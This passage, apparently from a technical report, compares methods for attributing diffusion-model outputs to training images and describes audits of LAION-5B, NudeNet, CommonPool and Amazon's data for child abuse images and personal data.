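Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 100,000 candidates from LAION-400M for each image. Retraining Stable Diffusion to check the results would have been far too expensive, so they tested only whether the fast search matched the slow method's rankings. The best results depended on text embeddings, which suggests that the slow method was ranking pictures partly by how closely their captions matched the prompt. Nobody has shown that the highest-ranked pictures were the influential ones. The candidates also came from a collection older than LAION-5B,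 and some may never have been in the model's training data.

A distilled search inherits its teacher's mistakes. It also learns only the ranking of the pictures, so, like TID, it can't show how much influence each one had. The initial selection by similarity, like the CLIP shortlist for DAS, can leave out influential pictures that don't resemble the output, and the network then can't learn that such pictures matter.

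Liu and colleagues' TIDE, which imitates their gradient method TID, doesn't need that selection. In each batch of training pictures, the program treats each picture in turn as the output and scores the others with TID. A batch of 100 pictures gives nearly 10,000 scores, which the program uses immediately without storing them. The training puts the most emphasis on the top of each ranking because people use that part.

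TIDE builds its embeddings from the intermediate numbers that the diffusion model computes while removing noise from a picture, condensing them into as few as 768 numbers. Collecting these during generation takes almost no extra computation, and TIDE can attribute an image in milliseconds with most of TID's accuracy. But each version of TIDE works only with the model and dataset it was trained for, and Liu and colleagues tested it only on small collections. Searching with TIDE also requires access to the diffusion model's internals, which outsiders usually lack.

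### Comparing patches without the model

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence from the pictures alone, so its method can be used when the model is closed but its dataset is public. It starts from the mathematical result that if a network minimised its training loss perfectly, it would denoise a picture by moving it towards a weighted average of the training pictures, with the closest counting most. Such a model could only reproduce its training data. One theory of how real models produce new images is that they apply the same rule to small patches, taking an ear from one picture and some sand from another.

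Zhao and colleagues turn that rule into a score. They add noise to the generated image and compare the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set:

weight of a training patch = e^(−squared distance ÷ (2 × noise variance)) ÷ the same quantity summed over all training patches

A training picture's score is the sum of the weights of its 100 best patches for each position, averaged over five noise levels. The patches range from 3 to 21 pixels across, with larger ones for noisier versions. A second comparison at half the resolution helps capture larger shapes. The result also shows which part of a training picture matched which part of the output, which a layperson can check by eye.

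In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the method predicted the effects of training data much better than CLIP similarity, and usually somewhat less well than D-TRAK. But they acknowledge that it gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data, and they call the result a principled guess about how the data might have influenced the image. In its defence, they report that the scores held up across several kinds of model, which suggests that different models generalise from the same data in similar ways.

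That defence is reasonable for research, but less so in a dispute. If a developer had removed the woman's photograph before training, patch comparison on the public dataset would still give it a score. So patch comparison can suggest which pictures to examine more closely, but it can't show that this model was trained on them.

The method would also be hard to apply to a web-scale dataset. Even if every picture in LAION-5B were only 64 pixels square, the program would have to compare each patch of the output with about 24 trillion patches from the dataset.

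### Planning for removal before training

A developer who has not yet trained the model can instead do as Dai and Gifford do, training several models on overlapping parts of the data and averaging their noise estimates at every step of generation. To remove a training picture, they drop the models that trained on it and generate the image again from the same noise.

The overlaps have to follow a plan. Suppose there are four models and each picture goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six pictures can each have their own pair. If the woman's photograph went to models 1 and 2, removing it means dropping both. Models 3 and 4 never trained on her photograph, but between them they trained on all the others, because each of those went to a different pair.

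The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of models. If each picture goes to 18 of 36 models, there are about 9 billion combinations, enough to give every picture in LAION-5B a different one. Dai and Gifford estimate that their approach could multiply the computation needed for training and generation by 10 to 50.

Generating a new image for every possible removal would still take too long. To search a whole dataset, Dai and Gifford calculate how the output would change if each model counted for slightly more or less in the average. They can then combine these numbers to estimate the effect of removing any picture.

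The approach also works for groups if the developer gives every picture in a group the same combination before training. Dai and Gifford tested this on seven classes of handwritten digits. When they removed the class that a generated digit belonged to, the new image showed a different digit 93% of the time. But removing some other class also changed the digit 43% of the time. Each removal left only four of the seven models, which also reduced the influence of pictures outside the removed class. Dai and Gifford prove that a perfectly balanced plan would need at least as many models as pictures.

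This method can't help with a model that already exists. It has one advantage for illegal material, because removing a picture's influence requires only the record of which models trained on it. A developer who finds CSAM in the dataset and deletes it could still test what it had contributed, using only a hash and that record.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method usually depends first on what a person has access to, and only then on accuracy. Someone with only the harmful image can use none of these methods, and someone who also has the dataset can use only patch comparison. The developer can use almost any of them. The times below come from different machines and mostly from collections of 50,000 to about 118,000 pictures, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

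| Method | Access needed | Cost per generated image | Single pictures or groups | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient methods such as DAS | Weights and training pictures | About 12 seconds for DAS in Murata and colleagues' test, after nearly 29 hours of preparation | Single pictures | Many outputs from a small model or an adapter |
| MUCS | Weights and training pictures | 23 to 57 minutes | Single pictures | A few important outputs from a model with a modest training set |
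| AbU on one region | Weights and training pictures | Up to a few hours | Single pictures | Only one object in the image is in dispute |
| GUDA | Weights, and training pictures sorted into groups | 2 to 18 seconds, after 1 to 7 hours of preparation | Groups | The question is about a known source or category |
| Distilled search (Wang and colleagues) | Weights and training pictures to build it, embeddings to use it | 19 milliseconds | Single pictures | A service needs a quick shortlist, or outsiders need to search |
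| TIDE | Weights and training pictures to build it, weights to use it | Milliseconds | Single pictures | A developer wants to attribute every image as the model makes it |
| Patch comparison | Training pictures only | Grows with the number of patches in the dataset | Single pictures | The model is closed but the dataset is public |
| Planned ensemble | Control over training | One new generation per removal, and 10 to 50 times the usual training cost | Either, but groups must be chosen before training | A new, fairly small model must allow tests of removal |

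## Checking whether an attribution is right

Every method in the table above can rank pictures or groups of pictures, and every ranking puts something first. If MUCS ranks a photograph of a Bedlington in a kitchen first for the woolly dog, the developer still doesn't know whether that photograph had any effect on the generated dog.

Liu and colleagues conclude that plausible matches are not by themselves evidence of a correct attribution. When they compared rankings of training images for a generated image of a skateboarder, every method put skateboarding scenes at the top, including two that only measured resemblance and made no use of the generator. A better test is to remove the top matches from the training data and see what changes.

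### Removing the pictures and retraining

Following Dai and Gifford's procedure, the examiner removes the training pictures that the attribution method ranked highest, retrains the model from scratch, and generates the image again from the same seed and prompt. If the attribution was right, the new image should differ from the old one. Retraining changes the image a little whichever pictures are removed, so the examiner repeats the test with an equal number of randomly chosen pictures. The result supports the attribution only if removing the top-ranked pictures changes the image more than removing the random ones.

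This works because of seed consistency: two models trained separately on the same or similar data tend to make much the same image from the same starting noise. Without it, the image would change after any retraining, so a change would not be evidence that the removed pictures mattered. Georgiev and colleagues used this property in 2023 to check whether removing the highest-ranked pictures stopped a model from reproducing 60 generated images.

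Wang and colleagues, who developed AbU, ran an especially thorough version of this test. They generated 110 images with a model trained on the 118,287 photographs of MS-COCO. For each image and each of 12 attribution methods, they trained three new models, leaving out the method's top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs. This took nearly 4,000 training runs.

The random removals show why the control is necessary. The CLIP similarity between old and new images averaged about 0.79 whether 500 or 4,000 random pictures were removed, so nearly all of that change must come from chance in training. Removing the 4,000 pictures that AbU picked lowered the similarity to 0.64. Reporting only the 0.64 would exaggerate those pictures' influence, because the similarity would have fallen to about 0.79 anyway.

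The experiment had no clear winner. By CLIP similarity, AbU and D-TRAK did no better than a simple search for similar-looking images with DINO, a general-purpose image model, with all three at 0.63 or 0.64. By pixel difference, removing the training images D-TRAK identified changed the generated images most.

### The linear datamodeling score

Few researchers have enough compute to train thousands of models for one test. The linear datamodeling score takes less compute because one set of models, retrained on random subsets of the data, can be used to test every method on every image. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues reported for TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS are linear datamodeling scores.

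The researcher predicts how the subsets will rank by adding up the attribution scores of the pictures in each one. The subsets with the highest totals should give the lowest losses on the generated image. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted order and the actual order.

Suppose the training set has four pictures, and a method scores them A = 5, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 0, where a higher score means that the picture helps the model more with this output. The researcher trains four models on two pictures each:

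| Training pictures | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after training | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 | 0.14 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 3 | 0.12 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 |

Two of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. With n models, the formula is:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8

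That is 80% on the earlier scale. A completely reversed prediction would score −1.

Georgiev and colleagues used 100 random halves of each dataset. They trained five models on each half and averaged the results to reduce the effect of randomness in training. This took 500 training runs per dataset, but testing another method doesn't require repeating them.

The score has serious weaknesses. Wang and colleagues object that it assumes the scores a method gives individual pictures can be added up, which doesn't hold for similarity search or their own unlearning method. A method could therefore rank pictures well and still do badly on this measure. The score is also usually based on the loss, and Lin and colleagues showed that two models can have the same loss on an image and still generate different images.

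Random halves are also a poor test of the usual complaint because they almost never leave out a large group of images entirely. If a dataset has 1,000 images of Bedlingtons, a random half will nearly always contain between 450 and 550 of them, so the test can't show what happens when the breed is missing.

### The AUC

Serrà and colleagues reject the linear datamodeling score and go back to removing the top-ranked pictures. They summarise the result as an AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that an image regenerated after the method's removal has changed more than one regenerated after random removal.

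For example, suppose three images have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 to their originals after random removal. After the method's removal, the similarities are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. There are nine ways to pair a number from the first group with one from the second. The 0.95 and the 0.90 are each higher than all three numbers in the second group, and the 0.80 is higher than two of them:

AUC = (3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 9 = 0.89

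The earlier table of TID's versions used this score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The AUC measures how reliably the images change, so it can be high even when the changes are small. If the second group's values had been 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, the AUC would have been a perfect 1, even though those images changed less on average than the ones in the example.

The AUC also depends on how many pictures the researcher removes, so two AUCs are comparable only if the removals were about the same size. When Liu and colleagues raised the share removed for each image from 1% to 5%, TIDE's AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.784 to 0.938.

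### The 2026 comparison

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods on CIFAR-10, MS-COCO and ArtBench-10, a collection of 49,917 paintings. As in their comparison of versions of TID, they removed each method's top 2% of pictures for all 20 generated images at once and retrained. They kept the training settings and the sequence of random numbers the same, so that less of the change would come from chance.

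They measured similarity in four ways. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and LPIPS uses a neural network to approximate how alike two pictures look to people. SSCD is the copy detector used in the earlier search for near-copies, and CLIP similarity mostly reflects the pictures' subject. The table gives the average of the four AUCs over six runs, with its standard error.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
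|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 ± 0.007 | 0.590 ± 0.029 | 0.704 ± 0.026 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 ± 0.019 | 0.567 ± 0.032 | 0.731 ± 0.027 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 ± 0.033 | 0.720 ± 0.029 | 0.711 ± 0.028 |
| DAS | 0.762 ± 0.035 | 0.804 ± 0.022 | 0.733 ± 0.024 |
| MUCS | 0.870 ± 0.021 | 0.850 ± 0.012 | 0.738 ± 0.022 |
| TID | 0.835 ± 0.027 | 0.889 ± 0.009 | 0.783 ± 0.020 |
| TIDE | 0.858 ± 0.013 | 0.850 ± 0.011 | 0.748 ± 0.018 |

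On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, the best attribution methods perform far better than simply searching for training images that resemble the generated one. This is good evidence that they detect something about the model that a similarity search misses.

The advantage nearly disappears on MS-COCO, the most varied of the three collections. DINO scored 0.731, DAS 0.733 and MUCS 0.738, which are practically the same. TID did better with 0.783, meaning that an image changed more after TID's removals than after random ones in about 78 of 100 comparisons, against 73 for DINO. If the two methods' results were independent, TID's lead over DINO would be only about one and a half times its standard error. Liu and colleagues used the same runs for both, so comparing them image by image might show more clearly whether TID is better.

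The choice of similarity measure can also change which method scores best. With CLIP as the measure on the MS-COCO images, DINO scored 0.811 and TID scored 0.788. This is probably because searching for lookalikes returns pictures of the same subject, and CLIP is sensitive to changes of subject.

Random removal lowered the images' average similarity to the originals by 2% to 3%. TID's removals lowered it by 16% to 19%, but they took out nearly a third of the training data.

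On CIFAR-10, TID selected about 15,400 training pictures for 20 generated images. Removing them all together saves a great deal of computing, but it weakens the conclusion. If a generated horse changed, the cause may have been pictures that TID had selected for a generated lorry. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining separately for each image. Neither design tests the pictures one by one, so a selection that passes may include hundreds of pictures that made no difference.

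The comparison is also slightly unfair to the similarity searches. They often picked the same pictures for several images, so there were fewer to remove. On ArtBench-10, CLIP selected 10,349 different paintings, TID selected 14,231 and random selection gave 16,589. Some of CLIP's low score there may be due to fewer paintings being removed.

Liu and colleagues' comparison is more careful than most, but they had a stake in the result. They developed TID and TIDE, and Serrà, who led the work on MUCS, also co-wrote the TID paper.

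### Small pictures, small datasets

The CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and the others were shrunk to 64 pixels. LAION-5B is about 50,000 times as large as MS-COCO, the largest of the three collections. Even at this small scale, the comparison required about 160 training runs. Serrà and colleagues report that training one such model takes one to two days on an H100 processor.

None of these experiments involved retraining a commercial generator. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that attribution may be less reliable with larger datasets, and with data that is either highly redundant or very sparse. A web-scale dataset is probably both, since it can contain a huge number of beach photographs but only one photograph of a particular dog.

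The evidence on larger models comes from training them a little further. Wang and colleagues used 20 versions of Stable Diffusion, each customised with one or a few pictures of an object or an artist's work. They generated 400 images and checked whether attribution methods could find the customising pictures among 100,000 others from LAION. AbU matched the best similarity searches for objects and did clearly better than them for artists' styles. D-TRAK did worse than AbU on both, and Wang and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's approximations may be less accurate in larger models.

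In this test the right answer is known in advance, which is rare. But a few pictures just used to customise a model leave a much stronger trace than they would among billions of others, and Wang and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to large training sets. Murata and colleagues' test of GUDA on art styles has the same limitation. These experiments are more relevant to adapters than to the base model.

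The full test is practical for an adapter, but retraining it once without each of the twenty dog photographs is not enough, because the output varies by chance between training runs. The investigator should also train the adapter several times on all twenty to measure that variation, then check whether leaving out the disputed photograph changes the output by more.

An outsider can do none of this with a closed commercial model. Zhao and colleagues developed the patch comparison for such cases, but they still call effective attribution without access to the model an open challenge.

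### Why removing a picture may change nothing

In these tests, Serrà and colleagues removed up to about a third of the training pictures at random, retrained, and got images that were "strikingly" similar to the originals. The nominal figure is 40%, because they combined 20 random selections of 2% each, but some pictures were selected more than once. A picture has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of escaping all 20 selections.

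The reason is redundancy: as Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed, the remaining pictures are similar enough to have much the same effect on the model.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, went further and replaced every training picture. They drew two non-overlapping sets of photographs from a collection of faces with duplicates removed. They trained one model on each set, then had both models generate images from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs in each set, both models copied their own training pictures, so the two outputs showed different faces. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training pictures but had distortions. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the pictures in either set.

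Suppose that one of the 100,000 photographs in the first set shows a man who objects to the generated face. The second model made almost the same face without training on any of those photographs, so his cannot have been necessary for a model to make such a face. An attribution method would still rank all 100,000 photographs and put one of them first.

The photographs mattered as a group, because neither model could have drawn a face without many of them. But the output depended on what the faces had in common, and almost any other large set of similar faces would have worked as well. For an ordinary subject, "this picture caused that output" is therefore usually the wrong kind of claim, however the law treats a contribution that changed nothing by itself. It makes more sense to ask how the output would change if a whole category or source were removed from the training data.

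Rare subjects are different because even a web-scale dataset may contain only a dozen photographs of a private person or one of an unusual dog, far fewer than a hundred thousand faces. For these subjects, the model probably behaves more like those trained on the small sets in the experiment, where each picture mattered a great deal. Attributing an output to a single picture is most reasonable when the subject is rare, the output is a near-copy, or someone trained an adapter on a few images.

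A later experiment suggests that fine detail may be another exception. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the work on faces and confirmed the main result, including for two other ways of training the models. They then added varying amounts of noise to 200 pictures and gave the same noisy pictures to both models. Under heavy noise, the models changed a picture in almost the same direction. With less noise the directions differed more, and at the lowest level their cosine similarity was 0.55. The two versions of a lightly noised picture also moved further apart as the models cleaned them, although the results still looked alike.

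The last steps of generation, when little noise remains, mostly affect details. A generated Bedlington terrier might therefore have much the same shape whichever photographs of the breed the model trained on, while the exact curl of its coat depends more on particular photographs.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Pavlova and Wei also found that the models were bad at removing very slight noise and could produce a picture further from the clean one than the noisy version was. Some of the disagreement may therefore be error unrelated to which pictures were in which set. Their result is a reason not to say that the choice of training pictures never matters, but it doesn't identify any picture that mattered.

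### When methods and training runs disagree

Redundancy may also explain why methods that do well in the same test select different pictures. For ArtBench-10, the top 2% is about 1,000 paintings. Serrà and colleagues found that MUCS and DAS shared only about a third of their selections. DAS and D-TRAK, which are closely related, shared 61%, and MUCS and DINO shared 15%. Two random selections would share 2%.

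If many different sets of paintings can support the same output, removing either of two quite different selections could change it, and both methods might be partly right about the group. But if MUCS selects a painter's work, there is only about a one-in-three chance that DAS selects it too, so a claim about that one painting would depend heavily on which method was used.

Combining the methods doesn't reliably solve this. Serrà and colleagues merged the rankings of seven methods, giving the better ones more weight. On MS-COCO the AUC rose from 0.757 for MUCS alone to 0.801, and on ArtBench-10 it rose slightly, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 0.897 to 0.834.

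A method can also do well in one laboratory and badly in another. AbU did when Serrà and colleagues ran it and got AUCs of only 0.510 to 0.548. The two laboratories used different models and removed different numbers of pictures. AbU also works best when applied to the cross-attention weights, which process the prompt, and Serrà and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model took no prompts. This may partly explain the low AUCs, and it is a reason to test a method on the kind of model in dispute.

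The same method can give different results on the same dataset when researchers retrain the models. MUCS was 0.037 ahead of DINO on MS-COCO in Serrà and colleagues' comparison, but only 0.007 ahead in Liu and colleagues' later one. CLIP's score on ArtBench-10 fell from 0.654 to 0.590.

This variation also limits what retraining can prove about a model already in use. Developers usually train a large model once, and a photograph might have had an effect in that run that it would not have in another. Retraining without the photograph shows what tends to happen when it is left out. Averaging over several runs gives a better estimate of the photograph's usual influence, but it can't recover exactly what happened in the original run.

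Attribution scores can also be manipulated, so a ranking from someone with an interest in the result needs an independent check.

### A checklist for an attribution report

Someone who receives a report naming influential pictures can go through these questions:

- Did the examiner use the model that made the image, and the data that the developer trained it on? Results from a public dataset or a similar model are only a guide to where to look.
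- Did anyone remove the named pictures and retrain? Otherwise the report contains an untested ranking, however convincing the top matches look.
- Did the examiner also remove an equal number of random pictures? Without this control, ordinary variation in training can pass for influence.
- Were the seed, the prompt and the settings the same each time? If not, the image could have changed for other reasons.
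- How many times did the examiner retrain? One run with the pictures and one without are not enough to rule out chance.
- How many pictures did the examiner remove, and were they all selected for this image? A large removal covering many outputs says little about one picture and one output.
- How did the examiner measure the change? The report should use more than one measure, give the size of the change, and show the images, unless they are illegal or would harm someone.
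- Did the method beat a plain search for lookalikes on this kind of model and data? On MS-COCO, most methods barely did.
- Were there duplicates or many similar pictures in the training data? If so, the effect of removing the whole group is more informative than the rank of one picture.
- Does another method select the same pictures? Disagreement is a reason for caution, but agreement can't replace retraining.
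- Does the conclusion match the test? Removing 1,000 pictures can support a claim about those 1,000 together, but not about the photograph at the top of the list.
- Can someone else repeat the work? An independent examiner needs the scores, the list of removed pictures, the seeds and the training settings.

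## Auditing a dataset for abusive material

Hardly anyone could lawfully apply this checklist to child sexual abuse material, because an examiner who removed the named pictures, retrained the model and compared the results would have to possess the pictures and might generate new ones. An investigator who suspects that a model was trained partly on abuse images therefore starts with the membership claim, that the pictures were in the dataset. Testing that claim requires an audit, a search of the dataset for material that should not be there, which an auditor can do without looking at any illegal images.

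### Searching without looking

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises who can hold CSAM and its hashes in the United States. Members of the public can have neither. AI developers can obtain the hashes but, with narrow exceptions, not the images. The police can hold both, and so can hotlines, which receive reports of abuse images and work to get them removed. The American hotline is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which Congress established.

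A hotline computes hashes of the abuse images it holds, and the auditor checks whether any picture in the dataset has a matching hash. Many auditors use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service based on perceptual hashes. The auditor sends PhotoDNA a link, the service fetches the picture, and the auditor learns only whether it matched. Analysts at a hotline then look at the matches and reject any false ones.

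Hashes can only find pictures that a hotline has already seen. To look for new ones, an auditor can use a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse. Training it requires real abuse images, so its makers need an authorised partner. Because its scores are only estimates, an analyst still has to check the pictures with the highest scores.

The rules differ between countries, and researchers have found ways to work within them. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), one American academic sends material to colleagues in Canada, where the law makes exceptions for research. The Internet Watch Foundation works under an agreement with British prosecutors. Two researchers at Purdue University have law-enforcement status and work in a secure police facility. Even where the law allows more people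 to view the material, there is good reason to keep the number small, since Kale and colleagues note that exposure to such images can cause trauma.

### The Stanford study of LAION-5B

In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and the entry had been removed. The AI researcher Alex Champandard noticed the exchange and later alerted Thiel to a suspicious entry, which led to Thiel's study for the Stanford Internet Observatory.

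Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people had suspected for some time that the dataset contained abuse images, but the evidence was anecdotal. Anyone who looked for proof risked breaking the law. The first sample that Thiel's team sent to PhotoDNA produced no matches.

Scanning the whole dataset would have taken 37 years, because PhotoDNA accepted only about five links a second by default. The team instead started with the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal, judging by their captions and LAION's automatic ratings. Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may lawfully view such material, checked the matches. The team then used the dataset's embeddings to choose hundreds of thousands more candidates for PhotoDNA.

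Two other checks covered what PhotoDNA might miss. Thorn's classifier scored pictures that PhotoDNA had not recognised, and the Canadian analysts looked at those with the highest scores. The team also compared cryptographic hashes from NCMEC with hashes in the dataset's metadata, which proved useful for finding illegal pictures. LAION (2024) explains that it had computed the metadata hashes in early 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' work on poisoning, so that users could detect substituted pictures.

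The Stanford team found 3,226 suspected items without viewing any abuse images, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. About one in every 1.8 million entries in the dataset was a suspected item.

Some of the other 2,218 were probably abuse images that had disappeared before anyone could check them, though others may have been mistakes. LAION describes the 1,008 as links that still worked in December 2023, and an analyst can't confirm a picture that is no longer online.

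Thiel also offered an explanation for why known abuse images were on mainstream platforms. Many platforms scan pictures when a user uploads them, but a picture posted before the scanning began may never have been checked. A scan can also miss a picture if a hotline adds it to its list only after somebody has posted it. Common Crawl collected old posts along with new ones.

LAION tried to filter out illegal material before publishing the dataset, but its lead engineer acknowledged in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". Thiel argues that if LAION had worked with a child-safety organisation, it could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset. That seems slightly too strong, given how incomplete the hash lists are, but LAION could have caught many of the images.

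### Why the count is probably too low

The report calls its result a "significant undercount" for four reasons. The hash lists don't include every abuse image, many links had stopped working, and the team had no access to the original pictures that LAION had processed. The automatic ratings that helped the team decide where to look were also often inaccurate.

About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. If those links were as likely as the working ones to have led to abuse images, the true total would be about 43% higher (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). Thiel expects that abuse images disappear faster than other pictures, which would make the true total higher still. Thiel told Hendrix that the estimate was 30% to 50% more than the team could analyse, with a "gut feeling" of two to five times what it found. The second range is only a guess and can't be tested with the study's data.

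LAION says its own count refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of links to abusive material. While preparing a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, it compared its hashes with more than 16 million from child-protection organisations and others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matches. It calls this an upper bound because many of the matched links were probably dead.

But 2,236 is only an upper bound for files already on the lists. LAION matched exact hashes, so it would have missed known pictures that a website had resized, as well as any picture that no hotline had seen. Whether dead links matter depends on when someone downloaded the dataset. A picture that went offline in 2023 isn't available to someone who downloads the dataset today, but a developer who downloaded it in 2022 could have trained a model on that picture.

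### From the dataset to the model

Confirming that an abusive picture is listed in LAION-5B doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it. Stability AI told 404 Media that its models used a filtered subset of the dataset, and that another company, Runway, released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel told Hendrix that the earliest models trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including pictures that LAION's classifier had rated as sexual. To determine whether a model trained on a given picture, an auditor would need a record of the pictures its developer downloaded and used.

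The study also didn't measure how much the abuse images affected what models generate, and Thiel's report was cautious about that effect. The Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement says more bluntly that the models "are trained directly on CSAM", which readers could easily take to mean that this material is why the models can produce abuse images. In the interview, Thiel still listed the material's effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as something for researchers to study.

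### NudeNet

Abuse images have also turned up in NudeNet, a dataset used to build safety tools that detect nudity. It holds more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported in 2025 that nearly 680 of them were images of minors that the charity knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. More than 120 showed victims whom the charity could identify or already knew of.

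That is roughly one image in a thousand, well over a thousand times the rate of suspected items in LAION-5B. The difference is not surprising, since NudeNet is mostly nude and sexual pictures, while LAION-5B is full of product photographs and landscapes. The Canadian analysts were also allowed to look at the pictures, and combined image matching with manual review. But they did not search for abuse images that were new to them, so the true number could be higher.

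The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works examined more closely, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier or model.

Researchers who downloaded the dataset may have had illegal images on their computers without knowing it. Those who used only the classifier never received the images, but they relied on a tool trained on them. The charity doesn't say it chose the 50 projects at random, so the 13 can't support an estimate of how many of the 250 had used the dataset itself.

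The classifier may still work well, but a team could have used NudeNet to make its own dataset safer and, in doing so, made further use of pictures of abused children. The charity recommends that university ethics boards ask AI researchers where their data comes from, which would at least make somebody check before downloading it.

### Problems that hash lists can't find

Hotlines keep lists of known abuse images, but no comparable list exists for racist captions or family photographs. Auditors have to look for these by sampling the dataset, searching its captions or running detection programs, and their results depend heavily on how they define what they are looking for.

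In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published one of the first studies to document pornography in LAION's collections, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that Birhane and colleagues found significant rates of hateful content, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs in LAION-400M and the English-language part of LAION-5B.

LAION's main filter could not remove all the abusive material, because it used CLIP to measure whether a caption fits its picture, and a degrading caption can fit very well. Birhane and colleagues gave hypothetical examples in which a racist or misogynist description would pass the filter while a reasonable one would fail, so the filter could make the problem worse.

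Google's developers reached a similar conclusion about LAION-400M, which they had used to train the first version of Imagen. Their own audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and they judged the dataset unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version of Imagen and that later versions used no LAION data.

#### Private photographs of children

Many pictures of children in these datasets are innocent, but neither the children nor their parents agreed to their use. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B. One showed a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the information stored with the photograph gave both children's names and the hospital where the baby was born.

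The organisation reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset, and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children. These made up at least about 3% of the entries it reviewed. That share would be implausibly high for the whole dataset, so the reviewers presumably looked where they expected to find such pictures. The figure of 170 is a minimum and can't be used to estimate the total.

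A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported that the dataset also contained personal photographs of Australian children. LAION says that the organisation sent it 399 links and that only some of them contained private information, but that it removed all the matching entries. The two may disagree about what is private. A parent might object to any photograph of her child in a training set, while someone looking for names and addresses would find nothing wrong with most of them.

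Human Rights Watch argues that training on photographs of real children lets models create convincing fakes of other children. This is plausible for such photographs taken together, since a model has to learn what children look like from something. But removing these 399 links might not change what a model can produce. The families' complaint about privacy is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any effect on the model.

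#### Personal data in CommonPool

CommonPool's creators took more care over privacy than LAION had. They ran a face detector over the images, and their download program blurs every detected face unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed real human faces in at least 100 million images.

The makers tested the detector before choosing it, and it found 90.53% of faces, compared with 93.75% for a commercial alternative from Amazon. In a collection of 12.8 billion images, missing about one face in ten leaves an enormous number of people recognisable. The published face locations also make it easier to extract the faces that the detector did find.

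Blurring faces leaves personal information in documents visible. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and estimate that at least 136,000 of its images are people's résumés. By the time of their study, people had downloaded the dataset and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. Anyone who wants to be removed must first find out that they are in the dataset, and most people have no reason to check.

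CommonPool's makers also filtered out pictures that a classifier had flagged as sexual. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), which introduces a captioned dataset called PixelProse, describes how the dataset's creators ran PhotoDNA, which checks images against hashes of known abuse images, on the pictures they had taken from CommonPool. They removed all 92 matches. A hash check takes little computation, and this one apparently caught abuse images that the classifier had missed.

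### Amazon's million reports

Outsiders could audit LAION-5B and CommonPool because their makers had published them. Thiel suspects that closed datasets have the same problems to varying degrees, but only their developers can check. Google and OpenAI have said they scan their training data and have found possible CSAM. Anthropic also scans its data but has said it had reported none. Amazon has reported by far the most.

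Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its models. In 2025 its scanner flagged 1,098,047 as possible CSAM. Amazon removed them all and reported them to NCMEC. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley on 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) said that human reviewers had since confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 251, and found that the rest were false positives.

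The main reason for this was the threshold. Resizing or recompressing a picture slightly changes its perceptual hash, so a scanner can't rely on exact matches. Instead, it counts two hashes as a match if the difference between them is below a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered pictures but also flags more innocent ones. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, which carries Bloomberg's investigation, quotes an Amazon spokesperson saying that the company deliberately chose an "over-inclusive threshold".

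Abuse images were so rare that even a low error rate made nearly all of the scanner's flags false alarms. Suppose the "billions" of items Amazon scanned were five billion. The scanner would then have wrongly flagged only about one innocent item in 4,600, but fewer than one item in a million would have been a confirmed abuse image, leaving 250 false alarms for every real case.

Amazon's loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a dataset. A developer with billions of pictures loses little by discarding a million harmless ones, and missing an abuse image is much worse. But each false report to NCMEC can waste the time of staff who are trying to find children in danger. Amazon could have used the loose threshold to decide what to delete and had people check the matches before deciding what to report.

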